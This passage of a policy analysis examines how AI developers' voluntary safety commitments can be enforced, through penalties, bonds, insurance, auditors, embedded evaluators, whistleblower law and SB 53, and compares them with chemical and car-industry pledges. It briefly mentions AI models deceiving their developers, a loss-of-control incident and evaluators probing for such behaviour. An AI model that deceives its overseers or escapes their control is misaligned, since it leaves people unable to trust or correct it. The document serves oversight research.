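The memorandum gives California much of what a counterparty needs. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The office can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require the 21-day notice, and a decision to release a dangerous model is not such a transaction.

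In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, who can't easily act for themselves. California's memorandum applies only to its two parties, so critics have to persuade an attorney general to use it. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 groups asked California to revisit the deal (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued on a separate ground, claiming that the company had breached its charitable trust. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI the same month (Atkins, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026).

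The attorneys general had the most bargaining power before they signed, because OpenAI needed the restructuring to attract investors. Business Standard reports that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the attorneys general signed. Once the restructuring was complete, they could no longer threaten to block it and would have to go to court.

### What has happened since

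OpenAI has met the terms that outsiders can most easily check. It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who sits only on that board. The critics' site *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, but notes that nine of the 11 directors sit on both boards.

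There is also some evidence that the committee uses its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. But in May 2026 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested two model delays and that its requests for information had caused others. Nobody has explained publicly what the committee was worried about, so it is hard to tell how much this proves.

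For many of the other terms there is almost no public evidence. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them in September, before Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, could only presume compliance on another eight, and found possible breaches of three, including the rule about considering only the mission. The group is not neutral, since one of its authors is also a lawyer in a suit against OpenAI. That makes the eight "presumed compliant" ratings more telling, because even a hostile reviewer found nothing to contradict the company on those terms.

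The possible breach of the mission rule concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the group's report, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The public doesn't know whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. Even a serious mistake by staff might not breach the rule, which covers decisions by directors and committee members. Proving a breach would also mean proving what those people had in mind.

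California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, but neither of its two claims is for breach of the memorandum. The state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation, and no court has yet ruled, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

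The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a counterparty with a right to regular meetings and timely information could not find out what it wanted to know. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state.

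The state chose claims it could have brought without any agreement. Four nonprofit groups rely on the same unfair competition law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which also targets Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The memorandum may still matter in court, but so far California's general law has been more useful.

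### What to examine when nobody bargained

A reviewer can begin by checking whether anyone bargained with the company. One sign would be that officials turned down an offer and the final version went further. De Beers, for example, had to go from cutting its purchases to ending them, and OpenAI had to abandon its plan to separate the nonprofit from the business. A government's involvement alone is weaker evidence, because officials may simply have welcomed a text that the company wrote.

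If nobody bargained, the reviewer has no reason to presume the promise is a fair exchange for the displaced rule. The reviewer has to ask what a careful counterparty would have asked. Which models will the developer test, and what will it do if a test goes badly? How will outsiders find out? Can the developer change the promise without anyone else's consent? The developer has most of the information, so a reviewer can reasonably count a missing answer against it.

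This kind of review takes more expertise than a deferential one. A judge reviewing an antitrust settlement starts with a complaint, the agency's explanation and public comments, while a reviewer of a promise to test for biological weapons needs people who understand the tests. Delaware could hire an investment bank to value a stake in OpenAI, but there is no comparably established way to buy an opinion on whether the company's safeguards are good enough. Bonds, insurance, audits and liability can supply some of what is missing, but the review is still necessary.

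### Don't regulators judge unpriced measures all the time?

The lack of a price is no reason to reject an AI developer's promise, because regulators already make judgments without one. A drug regulator can decide whether a drug is safe without knowing what patients would pay for it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner refused two industry codes without putting a dollar value on either.

But these regulators manage without a price because they examine the substance. They usually have specialist staff, a standard set by law and the power to demand evidence or refuse approval. Even the court that upheld the Texas lizard plan deferred to an agency that had examined it. An outside researcher has neither power, and a legislature may have both but lack the staff. The objection therefore supports giving reviewers more resources rather than taking promises on trust.

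### Would a price have counted the harm to outsiders?

A price often wouldn't reflect the full value of a safety commitment. Suppose a customer pays $1 million extra for a tested model because the tests will save it $1 million in losses. If the tests also save other people $50 million, the price leaves out about 98% of the tests' value. The price of an emission allowance has a similar flaw, since it reflects what it costs companies to cut emissions, not the damage the emissions do. When a danger falls mostly on outsiders, a reviewer therefore loses less from the lack of a price than contract law would suggest. A price would still help show how much the developer had given up.

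The objection applies less to a counterparty, because an agency or an attorney general can bargain on behalf of outsiders. For AI safety, then, the lack of a counterparty is usually a greater loss than the lack of a price. But public officials can neglect outsiders too. Congress suspected this in the ITT case, and the Trump administration's settlement with Texas over the lizard may be a more recent example. A reviewer should find out whom the counterparty answered to, and give little weight to a bargain in which both sides wanted the same thing.

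## What can do the work of a price or a counterparty?

When nobody paid or bargained for a safety promise, money that the developer would lose by breaking it can partly substitute for a price. People outside management can partly substitute for a counterparty if they can see what the company is doing and object.

### How large must a penalty be?

A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it would cost at least as much as it would gain. Some breaches never come to light, so the penalty has to be larger than the gain:

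*chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the breach*

Suppose a developer has promised eight weeks of outside testing before each release. Skipping the tests would earn it $400 million by getting a model to customers ahead of a rival, and there is a 40% chance that anyone would find out. To cancel that gain, the penalty must be at least $1 billion, because 40% of $1 billion is $400 million. If only half of the detected breaches led to a penalty, it would have to be $2 billion. If exposure would also cost the developer $300 million in lost business, a $700 million penalty would be enough, provided it always followed detection. Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the penalty, so at 80% the original $1 billion falls to $500 million.

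California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It caps the penalty at $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). In the example, the developer would face an expected penalty of $400,000 for a gain of $400 million. To reach $1 billion, a court would have to impose the maximum for 1,000 separate violations. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Even if a court treated each of the 80 as a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum total penalty would be $80 million.

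Legislators had considered higher penalties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists lowering the cap from $10 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power involved for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Those penalties would have grown with the size of the project, though a first violation could have brought a $1 billion penalty only if the computing had cost at least $10 billion. Fines under the EU's AI Act, which can be up to 3% of worldwide turnover, could reach $1 billion for a company with a turnover of about $33 billion.

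### Four ways to put money behind a promise

A *forfeitable bond* is money that a developer deposits with a third party and loses if it breaks its promise. US coal companies post such bonds before they start mining, so that the authorities can restore the land if the companies don't. A developer that kept its word would give up only what the money could have earned elsewhere, which is $50 million a year on a $1 billion bond at 5%. A reviewer could also learn something about the developer's intentions from its willingness to post the bond, because a developer that privately saw a 20% chance of breaking the promise would expect to lose $200 million and would probably refuse. But the third party can act only on an event it can recognise, such as a release without a signed test report. A promise of "robust safeguards" is too vague for a bond, and someone still has to discover the breach.

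An *agreed penalty* is a sum, fixed in advance by contract, that the developer must pay if it breaks the contract. The developer keeps the money until then, and the other party has to notice the breach and sue to collect. English and American courts refuse to enforce penalties that are out of proportion to the interest they protect. When a breach is unlikely to be detected, deterring it may require a penalty that large, which usually has to come from a statute.

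An *insurance premium* can reflect an outsider's estimate of the risk. If an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a $500 million claim, it must charge the developer at least $5 million a year to cover the expected loss. If it thinks the developer's promised tests would halve that chance, it could charge $2.5 million less, and the discount would show how much it thinks the tests are worth. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer's work, and can raise the premium or cancel the policy. But its estimate covers only harm for which the developer is liable, up to the policy's limit. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, since the insurer will pay for part of the damage.

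Insurers have so far done more to exclude AI risks than to price them. In 2025 several American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. A few specialists do sell AI cover. Armilla, for example, began selling cover in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. These policies are mostly for businesses that use AI, so they are little help in estimating what it would cost to insure a leading developer against a catastrophe.

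*Liability* makes the developer pay people it has harmed. Victims can sue without anybody's permission, but they see the harm rather than the broken promise, and they may struggle to prove that one caused the other. Liability is also weaker when the harm exceeds what the company owns, since a company worth $100 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it. US law is still unsettled. A White House task force that met in late October 2026 is considering whether and how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

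### Who can stand in for a counterparty?

All four devices depend on somebody noticing a breach. Those who could notice one differ in who pays them, what they can see and what they can do about it.

| Substitute | Who pays | Who can see a breach | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that signs an agreement | Taxpayers | The regulator, as far as the agreement gives it access | The regulator, if the agreement or a law gives it powers |
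| Contract among developers | The signatories | Rivals, who see little of each other's work | Any signatory, in court |
| Independent auditor | Usually the developer | The auditor, within an agreed scope | The developer's board, unless a law empowers someone else |
| Evaluators inside the company | The developer, or the evaluators' own funders | The evaluators, within agreed limits | The developer, or outsiders who read the evaluators' reports |
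| Protected whistleblowers | The employee, who risks a career | Staff who do the work | Managers or public authorities |

A regulator's signature adds little unless the agreement also specifies what happens after a bad test result. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Haven (2024) asked what would happen if the tests found a problem. She also noted that a 2023 pledge to the equivalent British institute had mixed results. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the pledge, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had given the institute access to any model before release.

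The EU directives on old vehicles, electrical waste and batteries set stricter conditions. Member states can carry out parts of these directives through agreements between public authorities and companies. According to ClientEarth's *Self-regulation measures under the Ecodesign Directive* (2010), the agreements must be enforceable, be published, and include objectives and deadlines, and the authorities must check progress.

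In the same briefing, ClientEarth, an environmental law group, argued that companies should also be able to enforce industry agreements against each other. An agreement under the Ecodesign Directive was not binding under EU law. ClientEarth wanted signatories to make it a binding contract under national civil law, and the Commission to check this before recognising it. A court could then rule on compliance, and the contract would state who was responsible for what, so that sanctions were possible. ClientEarth relied on the Commission's own 2002 guidance on environmental agreements.

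AI developers would have a motive to enforce such a contract, because a rival that skips its tests gains an advantage. But they rarely know what happens inside each other's laboratories, and if they all found the terms inconvenient, they could agree to drop them. Giving a public body the right to sue as well would prevent them from doing so. Competition law is another difficulty, since an agreement among leading developers to delay releases could look like a cartel.

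### Auditors and the people who pay them

An auditor can check records that a rival or an outside researcher would never see. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for one, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already expanded their work with outside evaluators. Most of these evaluators are small nonprofits. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled who should fund them, how much access they should have or who they should report to.

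Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company, shows why funding matters. It chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it directly. The two firms already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an evaluator with no other business with Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

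Even a fully independent auditor has to rely on safety testing, which is an immature science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to generalise beyond the test settings. An auditor can more easily establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised than whether the model is safe.

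### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like access" to check its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that this was a great idea and said "we will do the same" (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

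Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, comes fairly close to this. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes six METR employees with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to black out information in categories defined beforehand.

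OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are narrower:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed.
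- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI has a large say in what the evaluators learn. It often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that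 none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo did secure some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A reviewer can draw inferences from such a refusal, as a judge can from a party's failure to produce a document.

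None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and promises, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is the most serious gap for judging commitments, because a counterparty would begin by asking whether the company was doing what it had agreed to do. The projects may still find dangerous behaviour in a model, which is valuable.

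Evaluators at either company can publish their findings, within limits, but nobody has to act on them. Amodei has called for laws that would change this. Earlier in 2026 he proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes audits and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. If a law required a developer to admit evaluators, the developer could no longer bargain over what they see by threatening to end their access.

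### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a breach before outsiders do. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

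These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who noticed skipped tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, and this list does not include outside evaluators. A developer can therefore invite evaluators in while its staff remain unsure what they may safely tell them. Adding evaluators to the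 list would be a small change to the law and would make both outside evaluation and whistleblower protection more useful.

### How law can harden a promise after it is made

Under SB 53, a voluntary framework becomes partly binding once a large developer publishes it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including how they define dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors and secure their models. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

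The developer still decides most of what the promise contains. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, though an earlier version would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give enough auditors time to enter the business. The legislature also dropped that requirement. The attorney general therefore has a duty to enforce but no routine evidence beyond published reports, whistleblowers and incident reports. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. For instance, it covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A loss of control that damages only property is covered if the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk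 of catastrophe.

*Deception law* can apply to promises that no AI statute mentions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, so a developer that advertises safety tests it doesn't run may break the law even though nobody bargained for the tests. In September 2026, an FTC investigation into leading AI companies was reported. The law firm Baker Botts says it covers possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, which a voluntary auditor has no power to do.

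Deception law is a weaker tool for enforcing the promise itself. The FTC must show that the company misled people about something that mattered to them, and it usually can't fine the company for a first deception. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order. A developer can also avoid a deception claim by promising nothing, or by announcing that it has stopped its tests.

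Several state bills address the lack of auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems and giving certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to pay for certification, but if the certifier were lax, victims would lose a legal remedy and gain little safety. California's AB 1405, from the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving the public a way to report their misconduct. Illinois's SB 315, one of the transparency bills that Anthropic backed, according to The Decoder, includes the audit requirement that California dropped.

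Congress can also override state laws, including SB 53. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei intends his proposals for federal legislation as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on state rules.

### Do promises with sanctions work in theory?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing to build a valuable AI technology. Taking precautions costs a company money and slows it down, but skipping them risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. In a simulated population of 100 companies, the less successful tend to copy the more successful.

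If ignoring safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster is below about 33%, the two companies do best by taking the risk. Above about 78%, each has reason to be careful anyway. In between, they would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to ignore safety.

The model then lets the companies commit to safety before they race. If both agree and one cheats, the other can slow it down at some loss to itself, or an outside institution can do so. Careful behaviour becomes much more common in the middle range, especially when punishment is effective and the punisher loses little. When the punisher loses a lot, companies that commit and then cheat can survive. Punishing all risky conduct, whether or not the company had committed to safety, also discourages risks that the model counts as worth taking. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments need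 enforcement to be effective.

The result supports adding sanctions to promises, but it depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that every breach is detected, whereas a real developer might have a 60% chance of escaping notice. It also assumes that a commitment takes effect only if both companies agree, and that a company that refuses goes unpunished. Leaving refusal unpunished suits a technology whose risks fall mainly on its maker. In the model, the careless company loses its winnings in a disaster and bystanders suffer no separate harm, which is why even a 30% chance of disaster can count as worth taking. If the disaster were a biological attack, the public would want companies that refused to commit to face rules too.

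### Would penalties make developers promise less?

A developer that can lose money by breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, as Australia's industry bodies seemed to do when they drafted an enforceable messaging code.

In the earlier worked example, where *a* units of safety effort cost *a*², the developer would spend up to 30 to remove a threat worth 3 units. It had a 50% chance of keeping its word, so its promise of 5.5 units was worth only 2.7. Now suppose that every breach comes to light and costs the developer 50, and that even an honest developer has a 10% chance of failing by accident. An honest developer then expects to lose 5 in penalties, which leaves 25 to spend on effort, so it promises 5 units. The developer no longer gains by cheating, so the public can expect 4.5 units from this smaller promise, compared with 2.7 from the larger one.

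A penalty of 250 would have the opposite effect. The expected loss from accidents would rise to 25, so the developer would promise only about 2.2 units, of which the public could expect 2. The public would be better off keeping the threat. Penalties therefore do the most good when they apply to deliberate breaches and not to honest failures.

Karnofsky (2024) gives a related reason for caution in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Such commitments are often vague and poorly justified, and he wants companies to revise them continually. Heavy penalties this early could lead developers to publish only what their lawyers were sure they could achieve. This is a good argument for sparing a developer whose new test doesn't work, but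 it doesn't excuse one that never ran the test or lied about the result.

A law can also set a minimum that developers' promises can't fall below. SB 53 sets one only for the subjects a framework must cover. For example, a developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to give them a fixed amount of time or to wait for their results before a release. The audits that California dropped would not have changed this, because the auditors would have checked each developer only against its own protocols.

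## Did voluntary commitments work in other industries?

The American chemical industry has long run a voluntary programme in which companies set their own goals, and economists have measured its effect on pollution and accidents. Three other programmes had firmer targets. European car makers promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions, car makers in the US promised to fit automatic brakes, and eight companies promised to phase out a toxic chemical.

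### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The programme did not displace any particular bill, but companies feared that a few bad performers would bring new regulation on the whole industry. The association had always seen protecting its members from such regulation as part of its job.

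The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that the codes never specified how much pollution a company had to cut. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could achieve by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

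To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that plants must send to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry usually emitted, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

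Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period, so comparing only the totals before and after could have made the programme look like a success.

### Separating the programme from its members

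Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. Companies that struggle to cut pollution may join to get advice or protect their reputation, and their slow progress then makes the programme look less effective than it is. The programme can also look more effective than it is if companies that had already planned cleaner plants join for the publicity.

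King and Lenox dealt with this by also comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and there were few, since membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to conclude that the programme had made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

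Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried another solution with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly change pollution at the plant they studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper or more attractive for the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any effect on pollution there should come from membership.

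By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of progress. The method fails if pressure in one place reduces pollution in another, as it would if Dow's engineers took a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana. Still, neither study found any sign that the programme reduced pollution.

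The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the figure was only 0.66 accidents, which would be a reduction of about 15%. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. One possible explanation for the contrast with pollution is that companies followed the codes where it was in their interest. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from toxic releases.

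### What outside certification changed

In 2005 the association began requiring members to be certified by independent auditors. Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change, so that industry-wide trends would not be mistaken for effects of certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

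These results don't prove that certification did nothing, because large year-to-year variation in the data could hide a small effect. But there is good reason to expect little effect, because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, without requiring its emissions to be below any particular level. An AI auditor who confirms that a developer has a safety framework and follows its own procedures would be doing similar work.

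Accounting for general trends can overturn a favourable result. In the EPA's 33/50 programme of the early 1990s, companies volunteered to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Innes and Sam (2008) note in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* that one study credited the programme with large reductions, while a later one argued that the effect disappeared once researchers allowed for changes over time.

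### Carbon dioxide from European cars

In 1996 the EU's governments set a goal that new cars emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The 1995 average was 186 grams. The European Parliament wanted legal limits, and in June 1998 the European Commission told it that binding legislation was an option if talks with the car makers failed. A month later the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) committed its members to an average of 140 grams by 2008.

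ACEA's commitment, reproduced in the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), assumed that it would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide as long as ACEA honored it. Companies rarely state so openly which rules they expect a promise to replace.

The target was precise, and governments could check it against their own data. But it was an average for the whole association. The 11 car makers agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute, and the Commission would not report each company's progress. A company could therefore do very little without anyone outside the industry noticing. ACEA and the Commission could also adjust the commitment if it harmed employment or competitiveness.

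The agreement included an early check. The Commission planned to consider a binding law if ACEA's average in 2003 was above the 165 to 170 grams that ACEA had estimated. The average was 162.5 grams, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). But the check was too easy, because it required less than half of the total cut in the first eight of 13 years. After 2003 the industry needed to cut 4.5 grams a year to reach its target, but it cut less than 1 gram a year over the next three years.

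IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006) reported that by November 2006 the Commission was preparing to push for legislation because the commitments had not delivered what it expected. ACEA's average in 2008 was 152.3 grams. Measured from the 1995 market average, the industry had made just under three-quarters of the promised cut. Japanese and Korean car makers, who had made similar promises for 2009, came much closer, at 142.6 and 141.8 grams.

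It is hard to say how much of the reduction the promise caused, because the three commitments covered almost every large car maker selling in the EU, leaving no group of non-members for comparison. Average emissions from all new cars fell by 3.3% in 2008, the largest drop since monitoring began, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). By then the Commission had announced a binding law. The campaign group Transport & Environment, in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), attributed that year's fuel-saving models to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes based on carbon dioxide. The financial crisis may also have contributed.

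The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009*, adopted in April 2009, set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and charged a premium for exceeding it, but still let manufacturers pool their results. New cars averaged about 127 grams by 2013, although road tests later showed that the official laboratory test increasingly understated real emissions.

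The regulation was also later and weaker than the original goal. The Commission admitted in 2010 that the EU was unlikely to reach 120 grams even by 2012. If the EU had legislated in 1998, companies would probably have won similar delays and exceptions. The fair criticism is that the agreement postponed individual targets and penalties by about a decade, while the industry fell well short of its promise.

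### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has found that these systems roughly halve the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front. In March 2016, 20 car makers promised the IIHS and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to fit the systems to nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA estimated that a regulation would take three years longer.

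Safety advocates, including Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and a former head of NHTSA, had petitioned for a binding standard that January. They objected that nobody could enforce a voluntary agreement, and they expected it to set weaker requirements for the brakes than a binding standard would. NHTSA rejected the petition a year later.

The promise succeeded in terms of the number of cars fitted with automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that half of the 20 companies had fitted it to more than 95% of their vehicles two years early, but that five were still below 50%. All 20 had passed 95% by the production year that ended in August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

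Many of these cars would have had the brakes anyway. Tesla, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had fitted them to at least 93% of their cars by 2018, as NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* shows. The best evidence that the promise made a difference comes from the slowest companies. Stellantis went from 43% to more than 95% in one year, just before the deadline, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors and Porsche made large jumps the year after. Customer demand alone is unlikely to have caused so many sudden increases around the same date. Each company also knew that the annual reports would name it, whereas the European car makers had avoided being named.

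The pledge's weakness was its low standard for braking performance. Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles* describes tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour. A system passed if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in one test or by 5 in both. A car could therefore approach an obstacle at 25 miles per hour, hit it at 15, and still meet the standard. The pledge also included no test for detecting pedestrians.

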